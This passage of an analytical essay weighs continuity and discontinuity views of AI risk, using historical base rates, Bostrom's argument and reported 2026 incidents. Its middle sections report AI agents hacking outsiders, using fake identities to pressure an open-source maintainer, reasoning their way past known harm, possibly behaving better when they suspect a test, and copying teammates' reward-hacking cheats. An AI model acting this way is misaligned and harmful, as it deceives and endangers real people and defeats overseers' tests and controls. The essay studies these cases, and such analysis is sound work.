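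METR also treated automated research and catastrophic risk as separate questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. To predict that an explosion in research would lead to catastrophe, a forecaster needs further premises about what the AI would try to do, what it could do with existing computers and machines, and whether anyone could stop it. Some of these premises may be quite probable. For example, a superhuman hacker wouldn't need a new factory to cause harm. But the premises need their own evidence, even if an explosion in research is very likely.

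Skeptics make the corresponding mistake when they cite the slow progress of steam, electricity or cars as conclusive evidence against an explosion. None of these technologies did its own research and development. Steam engines helped to fuel themselves by pumping water out of coal mines, but James Watt had to think of the separate condenser. The history of such technologies shows how fast progress goes when people supply all the ideas, and the argument for an explosion is based on the premise that people will no longer supply them all.

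Computer chips are a better comparison, because engineers have used computers to design them for decades. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in 2020 that keeping up the usual rate of progress in chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This supports the continuity view, because ideas got harder to find faster than better design tools could make up for. But the industry had to hire those researchers. If AI can do their work, a company could get 18 times as many by buying more hardware, and we can't infer from the chip industry's history what would happen then.

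## Judging the argument that AI is an actor and not a tool

People who think AI is new in kind often mean that it has goals and chooses how to pursue them. A loom had no goal, and its owner chose every step it took. Someone who asks an AI agent to find out why a website is slow leaves the steps to the agent, which might read the code, write to a supplier or delete a database that nobody mentioned. To predict harm from a very capable AI, a forecaster therefore needs to know what it would try to do, a question that made no sense for earlier machines.

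The contrast with older machines is slightly overstated, because some of them also pursue goals and find their own ways to reach them. A goal here is a result that a system's behavior keeps steering toward when circumstances change, whether or not the system is conscious. A thermostat has a goal in this limited sense, and a homing torpedo finds its own route to a ship. Chess programs find moves their programmers would have missed, but they can choose only among legal moves. AI agents can act in far more ways. One with an internet connection can do most of what a person can do from a keyboard, including lying to someone.

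### From goals to danger

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that such a system could be dangerous in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and developed it in *Superintelligence*. It doesn't assume that AI would be hostile. Each step needs something different to support it:

1. An advanced AI pursues some final goal. This needs a goal that outlasts a single task.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable AI won't automatically want what people want. To make a bad goal likely, and not merely possible, the argument needs evidence that training often fails to produce the intended one.
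3. Whatever the final goal, a few intermediate goals usually help: staying in operation, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming more capable and gaining resources. This needs a goal that more time and resources would serve. An AI that is booking a flight gains little from owning a power station.
4. People may want to switch the AI off or change its goal, so it has a reason to stop them. This needs an AI that understands its situation, doesn't value correction and expects resistance to work.
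5. It succeeds. This needs abilities that exceed people's defenses.

On step 2, both camps agree that alignment is unsolved, but that doesn't say how often training fails or how badly.

Step 4 depends heavily on supervision. Suppose an agent has a 60 percent chance of finishing its task if it respects its limits and a 90 percent chance if it secretly breaks them, but people will stop the task if they catch the agent. Breaking the limits then raises its overall chance of finishing only if the chance of getting caught is below one in three. Good supervision can restrain even an agent that cares only about its task, but this protection weakens as the agent gets better at avoiding detection.

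### Companies as artificial agents

A defender of the continuity view can accept that artificial agents with goals are dangerous and reply that people have lived with such agents for centuries, in the form of companies and bureaucracies. A company can pursue profit even if few of its employees care about profit, and a bureaucracy can follow its rules and produce a result that all of its clerks regret.

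The political theorist David Runciman develops this reply in *The Handover* (2023). He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man. States and corporations outlive their members, own property, owe debts and make decisions that no single member would make. Runciman therefore argues that people have already handed much of their power to artificial agents.

The novelist Charles Stross called companies "slow AI" in 2017, and *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (DeLong, 2025) applies the term to markets, bureaucracies and democracies. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used the comparison to criticize Silicon Valley. Elon Musk had imagined an AI that was told to pick strawberries and covered the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thought this resembled a start-up that pursues growth above all else, and suspected that technology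 executives were imagining AI as similar to their own companies.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Langdon Winner explained how a system can end up serving goals that nobody chose. Through what he called "reverse adaptation", people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. For example, a university that can easily count publications may start to value whatever produces more of them. Winner also read *Frankenstein* as the story of a maker who abandons what he has made, which puts the blame on poor supervision.

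In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) use the comparison to deny that AI is an agent, or at least that we should see it primarily as one. They argue that a large model lets people use information that others have accumulated, as print, markets and bureaucracies do. They cite the economist Friedrich Hayek, who saw market prices as summaries of facts too complex for anyone to grasp. The price of tin, for instance, reflects conditions in mines and factories that no buyer has visited. A language model similarly condenses a vast amount of writing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* calls it a "category error" to believe that such models are on their way to becoming agents with their own motives.

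This is a good description of a model that answers questions, but it fits an agent less well. Developers also reward models for completing tasks and connect them to tools, so they can change things in the world in ways a library catalog can't. The charge of a category error also fails on the paper's own examples, because a bureaucracy is a social technology and still acts when it evicts tenants.

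### Where the comparison breaks down

A corporation acts through people, who can refuse, resign or call a journalist. This safeguard doesn't always work. For about seven years, until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Engineers who knew kept quiet, and it was outside researchers who found that the cars polluted more on the road than in tests. But the company and the people in it could then be held legally responsible. Volkswagen paid more than $30 billion in fines, settlements and other costs, and an engineer and a manager went to prison in the United States.

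AI agents can refuse too, and some do. But copies of one model are less independent of each other than employees are. If 20 employees know about a fraud and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 88 percent. If 20 copies of a model each have the same 10 percent chance but always decide alike, the chance is 10 percent. Real employees influence each other and real copies sometimes differ, so the gap is smaller than in this example, but it probably exists.

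Speed is another real difference, though a plan that needs a person's approval still moves at that person's pace. A model has no money and can't go to prison, so courts have to hold its developer or user responsible. That works as long as courts can reach one of them, but it would fail if thieves had copied the model and were running it in secret.

Some differences make AI easier to control than a corporation. Investigators can put a model back in the same situation hundreds of times and change one fact each time, which nobody could do with Volkswagen's managers. Developers can also withdraw a model in a day. Some corporations were very hard to control, which makes the comparison with them less reassuring. The British Parliament passed its first major law to control the East India Company in 1773, but the company went on to command an army of about 260,000 men before the government took India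 away from it in 1858.

The comparison will also get weaker if companies replace their staff with AI agents, as *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts. Such a company would have the same goal as before but no longer employ people who could refuse to pursue it.

### An AI agent that tried to deceive a real person

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff who reviewed the 122 runs found ten in which an agent had acted against real people or organizations outside the test. They counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, though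 nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI accepts part of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had assumed their training made such instructions unnecessary. In some runs, an error in the task instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But the error doesn't fully explain the behavior, because the agent did much the same in other runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

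Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given this setup. Anthropic's first statement, reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was also about how to test agents safely. By October the company was also writing about the model's character. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

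In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to test whether the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. They added facts to the agent's notes that showed the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the notes also included an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

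The model took the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that this person was simulated, and sometimes treated the date, 2026, as evidence that its surroundings were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument like these, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that let the agent carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favored models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task, but they had no access to details of the training.

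Other models showed the same behavior, though less often. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the last stage of an attack on an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attempted it. The GPT-6 Astra figure is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs the model wrote, correctly, that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

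Anthropic's newer models may behave better because they were trained better, or because they more often suspect that their alignment is being tested. In the second case, their good results would be like those of Volkswagen's cars, which detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 percent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

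Such incidents seem to be rare, but nobody knows their actual rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, largely from the company's own tests and training. The search found four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other people's systems, all in tests that a partner had accidentally connected to the internet. Four in 481 million would be a misleading rate, because only 9.2 million transcripts showed even possible signs of internet access. The search also wouldn't reveal what agents do for customers. Anthropic (2026) mentions one case from ordinary use, in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to pressure him into changing his mind.

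### Cheating that spreads between agents

During the AISI tests, one agent left public messages with instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used what it left. So it matters whether bad behavior spreads between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The agent could honestly submit correct code or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

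| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always "rejected" | 34% |
| In networks of 256 agents, no cheating neighbor | 2% |
| In networks of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbor | 44% |

In one experiment, 33 percent of team members cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced this to their being told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the networks, warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating, which stood at 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent when those agents stayed silent.

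A secret shared goal would explain these results poorly. Conspirators wouldn't need a teammate's example to break the rule, and they wouldn't give up the plan when the work changed, yet all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on the second problem. The agents behaved more like office workers who pad their expenses because the accounts department keeps paying. Some may have copied simply because the teammate's code showed them how to pass a test that no correct solution could pass.

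The habit did carry over to new problems within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

The study is weaker evidence about AI agents in general. About 80 percent of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Susceptibility therefore varies between models, and developers may be able to remove it through training. But the results weaken the hope that one honest copy will expose the rest, because a single accepted cheat can influence nearly all of them.

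### Faulty products or a new kind of agent

On the continuity reading, these are faulty products under poor supervision. AISI gave powerful agents too much freedom and sometimes the wrong instructions, and an ordinary review by a careful person stopped the worst attack. In Vaid's experiments, an automated check rewarded the wrong answer, and the agents supplied it. Managers have long made the same mistake when setting targets for human staff. The remedies are familiar too: better tests, closer monitoring and a corrected model.

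The discontinuity reading starts from the fact that Mythos 5 used deception as a means to an end, though no one had suggested it. In the replays, it usually continued after learning that its target was real. A car with bad brakes fails to stop, but it doesn't deceive people to achieve a goal. AISI writes that such goal-directed deception had been largely theoretical until recently.

The discontinuity reading is right about the choice of means. The incident is good evidence that current agents can find harmful means useful, as step 3 of Bostrom's argument predicts. The rest of the argument has much less evidence to support it. The agent was pursuing the task that AISI had set, not a lasting goal of its own. AISI also reports that no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's own systems, although an agent trying to gain power or avoid shutdown might have done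 both.

Two kinds of evidence would help decide between the two readings. If the trouble is a product fault, then clear limits, working safeguards and retraining should remove it, even when a model sees no sign of a test. The instruction not to attack cut continued attacks from 25 in 25 replays to 3 in 25, a large improvement but still far too many for an explicit prohibition. If models have goals of their own, their misbehavior should serve the same end across unrelated jobs, even when that interferes with the job. For example, an agent might neglect a company's bookkeeping to copy itself to another server. In the AISI tests and Vaid's experiments, the misbehavior served the task people had assigned.

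Such incidents don't show that a machine rebellion has begun, because a collection of bad acts doesn't imply a unified will, just as a city's burglaries don't show that its burglars have a leader. Mythos 5 attacked a person while it was working and, when asked, said that the attack would be harmful, which doesn't look like how a system with one settled purpose would behave. It could have been lying, but showing that would require separate evidence.

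The opposite error is to infer from the word "tool" that AI is easy to control. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool and argue that people can keep control of it without technical breakthroughs. They may be right, but calling AI a tool isn't evidence that they are. A nuclear reactor is a tool with no goals, yet operators at Chernobyl lost control of one in 1986. A guide dog has goals of its own but is much easier to control. Whether or not AI is an actor, a forecaster has to estimate separately how well people can supervise and correct it.

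## Choosing historical comparisons and base rates

Forecasters have a good method for learning from past cases, but they first have to agree on which cases to use. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will look for precedents among earlier tools, while someone who thinks of it as an actor may look at the extinction of many of Australia's large animals after people arrived.

### Where the method works

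In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was helping to write a textbook on decision-making for Israeli schools. He asked his colleagues how long it would take, and they all guessed between one and a half and two and a half years. Then he asked the group's expert on school curricula how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this but hadn't used it in his own guess, and the book ended up taking eight years.

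In 1979, Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky published a procedure for avoiding this mistake. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past cases, finds out how they turned out, and starts from the average. The forecaster then moves from the average toward their own estimate, but only in proportion to how reliable such estimates have proved. Suppose similar textbooks take eight years on average, the team expects to take two, and such estimates correlate at 0.25 with actual results. The forecast should move a quarter of the way from eight to two, which gives six and a half years.

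Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, showed how well base rates can work. He and his colleagues collected the costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries and found that, on average, rail projects cost 45 percent more than planned and roads 20 percent more. In 2004 the engineering firm Arup used such data to check the budget for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies, which made about £320 million. Judging by past rail projects, they needed to add 40 percent, for a total of £357 million, to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 percent, for a total of £400 million, to have a four in five chance.

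Arup could consult dozens of finished railways whose costs were all measured in money, and nobody disputed that a tram line was a rail project. Forecasters of AI risk have few past cases, and they disagree about which ones belong in the reference class and what counts as the same outcome.

### One question and four classes

Suppose we ask whether AI will ever kill a tenth of the world's people within a few years, which is the catastrophe from the beginning without the 2035 deadline. Most reference classes contain no such event, but a short record without one doesn't prove the chance is zero. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds two imaginary cases, one where the event happened and one where it didn't. If something happened in s of n cases, the estimate is (s + 1) / (n + 2).

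| Class | Past cases | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 24 | No such catastrophe | 4% |
| Weapons able to kill a tenth of humanity | 2 | No such catastrophe | 25% |
| Failed technology scares | As many as we can list | No such catastrophe, by definition | Close to 0% |
| Arrivals of people among large mammals | 5 regions | 18% to 88% of genera died out | 18% to 88% |

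The 24 technologies, which range from farming to nanotechnology, come from a list by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. One is the three-masted sailing ship, which took Europeans to the Americas. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 56 million people there, about a tenth of humanity, had died by 1600, mostly from imported diseases. The deaths were spread over a century, so they don't meet our definition. If we relaxed the definition to include them, our estimate would double to 8 percent.

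The weapons are nuclear and biological, and an estimate from only two cases is barely useful. We could count years instead. There has been no nuclear war on this scale in the 81 years since 1945, so the same rule gives a chance of about 1 percent for next year and 10 percent for the next nine years together. The method gives no basis for choosing between counting weapons and counting years.

People often appeal to the class of failed scares, such as some people's fear in 2008 that a particle accelerator near Geneva would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. This class is useless for judging a new warning because we know that a scare belongs in it only after the scare has failed. A fair class would include every prominent warning about a technology, and some of those were right. Doctors warned in the 1920s that leaded gasoline would poison the public, and it did. Other warnings came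 to nothing partly because people acted on them, as programmers did by fixing date bugs before the year 2000.

The figures for mammals come from a 2004 review by Anthony Barnosky and colleagues, and refer to genera, or groups of related species. Africa lost 18 percent of its genera of large mammals and Australia 88 percent. One proposed reason is that African animals had evolved alongside people and learned to avoid them, which might encourage anyone who expects society to adapt to AI gradually. But the extinctions took thousands of years, and researchers still argue about how much climate contributed. The extinctions also offer no parallel to the fact that people design AI systems.

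The estimates range from almost 0 to 88 percent, and more careful counting wouldn't bring them closer. Anyone who picks the mammals as the comparison has already assumed that AI will compete with people and outthink them, which the skeptics deny, while anyone who picks the 24 technologies has assumed that it won't.

### What people mean by the "outside view"

Kahneman called this way of using past cases the "outside view", and the phrase became popular among AI forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, argued in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) that they had stretched it too far. He listed other things they used it for, including extending a trend, deferring to surveys or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting whatever sounds like science fiction. One model of AI timelines was on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed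 that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class.

Weak arguments can seem credible because they share the name "outside view" with a strong one. Someone who says that an AI takeover is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset, or may only feel that the idea is weird. Flyvbjerg's results support using datasets, but not dismissing an idea because it feels weird.

Kokotajlo also quotes someone who wrote that because nobody has seen AGI take off, we have to rely on the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the method would work much better if we had seen many takeoffs. He recommends dropping the phrase "outside view" and naming the method instead. By his definitions, an analogy is like a reference class but can have fewer cases and weaker similarities. All four classes in the table are therefore analogies, including the mammals, which people on his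 side of the debate like to cite.

A reviewer on the same forum thought Kokotajlo went too far. The reviewer argued that people also misuse the word "truth" and nobody proposes to ban it, and suggested asking speakers what they mean. Another reader found the two labels useful because outside arguments rely on patterns while inside arguments rely on mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's advice sensible but stood by his own. The reviewer's advice is enough for judging a forecast. We can ask for the list of cases behind it, and if there isn't one, treat the claim as an intuition.

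### Sudden jumps in technology

Kokotajlo had also helped compile a real list of cases. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology to learn how surprised we should be by one in AI.

AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If someone now reaches 800, they have made 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke from it.

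The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twelve of the trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events produced all of these jumps, including the first Egyptian pyramid, the transatlantic telegraph, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb. The researchers looked for likely jumps and asked other people to suggest some, rather than picking trends at random, so they describe their results as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

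#### The atomic bomb

Explosives are the clearest example. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the power of the best explosives rose over about a thousand years from half to twice that of the same weight of TNT. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as its weight in TNT. That increase took about 11 more doublings, which would have needed about 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data and puts the jump at around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

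Yet there was no clear jump in the cost of an explosion. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, and the average was $111,000 including the whole Manhattan Project. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but the cost advantage does seem to have come later. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950 atomic bombs cost about a tenth as much as firebombing for the same number of deaths.

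Someone who believes in continuity can therefore cite the cost, while someone who believes in discontinuity can cite the power, much as economic historians chose different measures of the Industrial Revolution. Power was the better measure for forecasting deaths, because a single airplane could now destroy a city.

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons often have a different jump in mind. They mean the moment when a pile of uranium starts a chain reaction. If each splitting atom causes 0.99 others to split on average, the reaction dies out. If it causes 1.01, the reaction grows about 21,000-fold over a thousand rounds. This resembles the threshold for self-improving AI, where λ+φ has to exceed 1. The comparison illustrates such a threshold, but the history of explosives is not evidence that AI research will cross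 one.

#### What the jumps tell us about AI

The 32 percent figure is the share of trends with a large jump anywhere in their recorded history, which for buildings goes back thousands of years, so it is not the chance that AI will have one. The average trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or roughly a 1 percent chance over nine years. The researchers preferred trends that looked jumpy, which biases the rate upward, but they also counted many centuries in which technology barely changed, which may make it too low for our own time.

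The rate also applies to one measure, while people measure AI in hundreds of ways. With enough measures, somebody will find a jump. Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures of how well it did its job. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, lost money for years and ended up laying telegraph cables. Its jump in size equaled about 400 years of earlier progress if we assume exponential growth, but only 11 to 13 years if we account for warships having grown faster than exponentially.

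The study found no jump of even ten years in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in the 2012 advance in image recognition. This is modest evidence that AI's abilities tend to improve smoothly, but it hardly affects Kokotajlo's current forecast, which has no jumps.

Smooth progress can produce a sudden effect if it crosses a threshold. Airplanes got faster and flew farther every year, but they couldn't compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could cover about 1,600 miles. When two pilots crossed it in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone who had followed both speed and range could have predicted this. For AI, it may be more useful to ask which thresholds matter, such as an agent being able to finish a job without help, than how often progress jumps.

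Grace also noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore signal faster progress to come, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

### Growth over thousands of years

Whether history favors the continuity view depends on how much history we use. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, while the growth of total world output has accelerated greatly over 10,000 years. Extending the shorter record suggests that steady growth will continue, while extending the longer one suggests a break from that trend.

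Robin Hanson made an early attempt to use the longer record, treating the past as a series of growth modes, each with its own steady growth rate. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 230,000 years when people hunted, every 900 years when they farmed, and every 15 years in industrial times. The shift to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the shift to industry made it about 60 times faster again. Another shift of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

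A person can expect a break with history while doubting, as Hanson did, that a single AI project would race ahead of the others. But his argument relies on two past transitions, which is as small a reference class as our class of weapons.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted one accelerating curve to the whole record, allowing for random shocks. In this model, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy raised to a power, B. If B is zero, growth is steady. In a comment on a post by Ben Garfinkel, Roodman estimates that B has been about 0.55 since 10,000 BC, which means that each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. If one doubling took 20 years, it and the infinitely many doublings after it would take about 63 years in total. In Roodman's model, output has an even chance of becoming infinite by 2047. Since output can't become infinite, he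 takes the result as a sign that the future could be unstable, with collapse possible as well as explosion.

A prediction based on a similar curve has already failed. In an article published by Open Philanthropy, Roodman recalls that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a line to world population in 1960 and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. That day has now passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. Population growth began to slow within ten years of the prediction, as families in richer countries had fewer children.

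Garfinkel objects in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data are too poor to show a long acceleration. Michael Kremer's classic 1993 paper used population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC that, as far as Garfinkel can tell, come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Errors in such figures can greatly change the estimated growth rate. If there were 200 million people in AD 1 and 450 million in 1500, population doubled about every 1,300 years in between. If there were 300 million in AD 1, it doubled about every 2,600 years. Both AD 1 figures are within the range of published estimates.

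Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that this may have been a single change rather than part of an older trend. A long reply under the post accepts that the early data are bad but defends the accelerating curve because it is simpler than a series of separate growth modes and better fits the years since 1500, when the data are more reliable and growth rose gradually. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* also calls the fit reasonable, though ambiguous.

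Garfinkel seems right about the data, so the long record shouldn't make anyone confident of an explosion. But the record weakens the claim that steady growth is normal, because steady growth at modern rates is only a few lifetimes old.

The mechanism behind past growth matters more than the shape of the growth curve. For most of history, more people had more ideas, which produced more food, which supported more people. This loop broke when greater wealth stopped leading to more children. If AI could do the work of people, the loop could restart, because extra output could pay for more chips to do more work. The historical case for explosive growth therefore depends on whether AI can replace human labor, which we can't learn from ancient population figures.

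### Two historians on AI

In October 2026 two historians gave opposite advice about historical comparisons. Adam Tooze, an economic historian, thinks such comparisons make people underestimate how new the situation is. In *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), he argues that people faced with uncertainty tend to choose stories that end tolerably. They compare the present to fascism, which lost, or to the nuclear arms race, which the world survived, and they mention the Manhattan Project more readily than Hiroshima.

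Tooze mainly argues against comparing the AI race to the Manhattan Project. The White House has made that comparison directly, according to *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (Caixin, 2026), a Chinese version of his column. Tooze replies that AI came out of private companies that built search engines and sold advertising, and that it runs on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He adds that the stock market wouldn't have crashed if the government had wound down the Manhattan Project.

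The difference in scale supports him. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* puts the cost of the bomb at roughly 1 percent of one year's American GDP, spread over a few years. Tooze's *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (2026) quotes an estimate of investment in data centers and related infrastructure of 3.6 percent of GDP every year from 2025 to 2032, or nearly 29 percent of one year's GDP in total. If this spending stopped abruptly and nothing replaced it, the direct loss would be close to the fall in American output during the 2007–2009 recession, though smaller to the extent that companies import the equipment. A government would therefore find it much harder to halt AI than the bomb.

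Tooze is less convincing when he suggests that historical comparisons generally console. Fortune (2026) compares AI spending to the American railroad boom that ended in the crash of 1873, which is not a comforting comparison. It also suggests that borrowed money can slow a technology as well as drive it, since railroad building fell sharply after the crash without any government deciding to stop it. Tooze also uses comparisons himself, explaining the AI race by mixing the plots of films about nuclear war and Wall Street.

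But he does identify a flaw in how people choose reference classes. If they pick only past dangers that ended well, they make the same mistake as the person who counts only failed scares. The historical record is also biased toward dangers that people survived, because no one would be left to write about a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Ada Palmer, who studies early modern Europe and writes science fiction, considers generative AI a stage of the computer revolution. In the interview *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), published by Asterisk, she says people in Silicon Valley ask her whether they have lived through six revolutions as great as printing, ten years apart. She answers that there has been one, the computer, and that its stages also include personal computers, the internet, cell phones and social media. Printing, too, kept having new effects for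 decades, through pamphlets and eventually newspapers.

AI Impacts' data on books fit this pattern. The number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it, and AI Impacts found no jump that clearly stood out from the noise. In *We are an information revolution species*, Palmer (2023) likewise argued that none of the later media arrived all at once.

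Palmer also dislikes what she calls "Great Forces" history, in which vast impersonal forces drive events and nobody has a choice. The novelist Ken Liu adds in the same interview that people invoke history to make their own projects look inevitable. He uses customer service as an example of continuity. Employers spent decades reducing the job to following a script, he argues, and after that it was easy to replace the worker with a language model.

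Palmer classifies AI by what it grew out of, and Tooze by who pays for it and why. Both could be right, since a late stage of the computer revolution could also be the first stage that an economy can't afford to stop. Neither classification settles what AI will do. Palmer's class has only one member, so it can't supply a base rate, and a printing press, unlike AI, couldn't write what it printed. The comparison with printing isn't especially reassuring either. Printing helped spread the Reformation, and the religious wars that followed killed millions, though printing was only one of many causes.

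### Rules for using comparisons

A forecaster can get some value from weak comparisons by being strict about how to use them:

1. Write down the outcome and the deadline before choosing any class. The figures in the first table have no deadline, so they can't serve as forecasts for 2035.
2. Use several classes, including at least one that someone on the other side would choose. Don't drop a class because its answer is unwelcome.
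3. Choose members without looking at how they turned out, and count only cases that are reasonably independent. With fewer than about ten, call it an analogy and give a wide range.
4. For each class, state the causal feature that puts AI in it. "Both are revolutionary" isn't a cause.
5. Write down the mismatches, and whether each should raise or lower the estimate.

For the catastrophe in our question, the last two rules might produce notes like these:

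| Class | Causal feature | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | People have to reorganize their work before the technology has much effect | AI can act and do research (raises the estimate) |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Rival states gain from being ahead | Most AI has peaceful uses (lowers it); private firms own it and copies are cheap (raises it) |
| All prominent technology warnings | People predict harm before they can observe it | Some of AI's own developers give the warnings (raises it slightly) |
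| Arrivals of more capable species | The newcomer wants the same resources and can outwit the residents | People design AI and can correct it (lowers it); AI could spread faster than a species (raises it) |

The causal features are the most useful part, because we can check them against evidence about AI. If AI agents stayed easy to correct as they became more capable, the mammals would become a poor comparison. The record of steam and electricity would be much less informative if agents instead began to resist correction and seek resources for their own purposes.

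## Choosing signs that tell the two views apart

Writing down why a comparison fits AI is useful only if someone later checks whether it still fits. Checking is hard because people can read most news about AI in two ways. When a model proves a famous theorem, people can see it as the start of an intelligence explosion or as a rich company having a good tool.

A useful sign is much more probable if one view is true than if the other is. Suppose next year's best model has a 99 percent chance of scoring higher on exams if the discontinuity view is true, and a 95 percent chance if the continuity view is true. A higher score would then be almost no evidence for either view. If the probabilities for some other event are 60 and 6 percent, its likelihood ratio is 10, and seeing it should change people's minds.

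The forecaster should also name the sign in advance, with a threshold, a deadline and someone to judge it. Otherwise it is easy to decide after a surprising event that one's own view had predicted it. The sign has to appear early enough to act on, so a catastrophe would not be a useful sign, even though it would settle the argument.

It is hard to meet all these conditions at once. People who disagree completely about 2035 may expect the same things next year, so the earliest signs are often the least useful for telling their views apart.

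### Two searches for near-term disagreements

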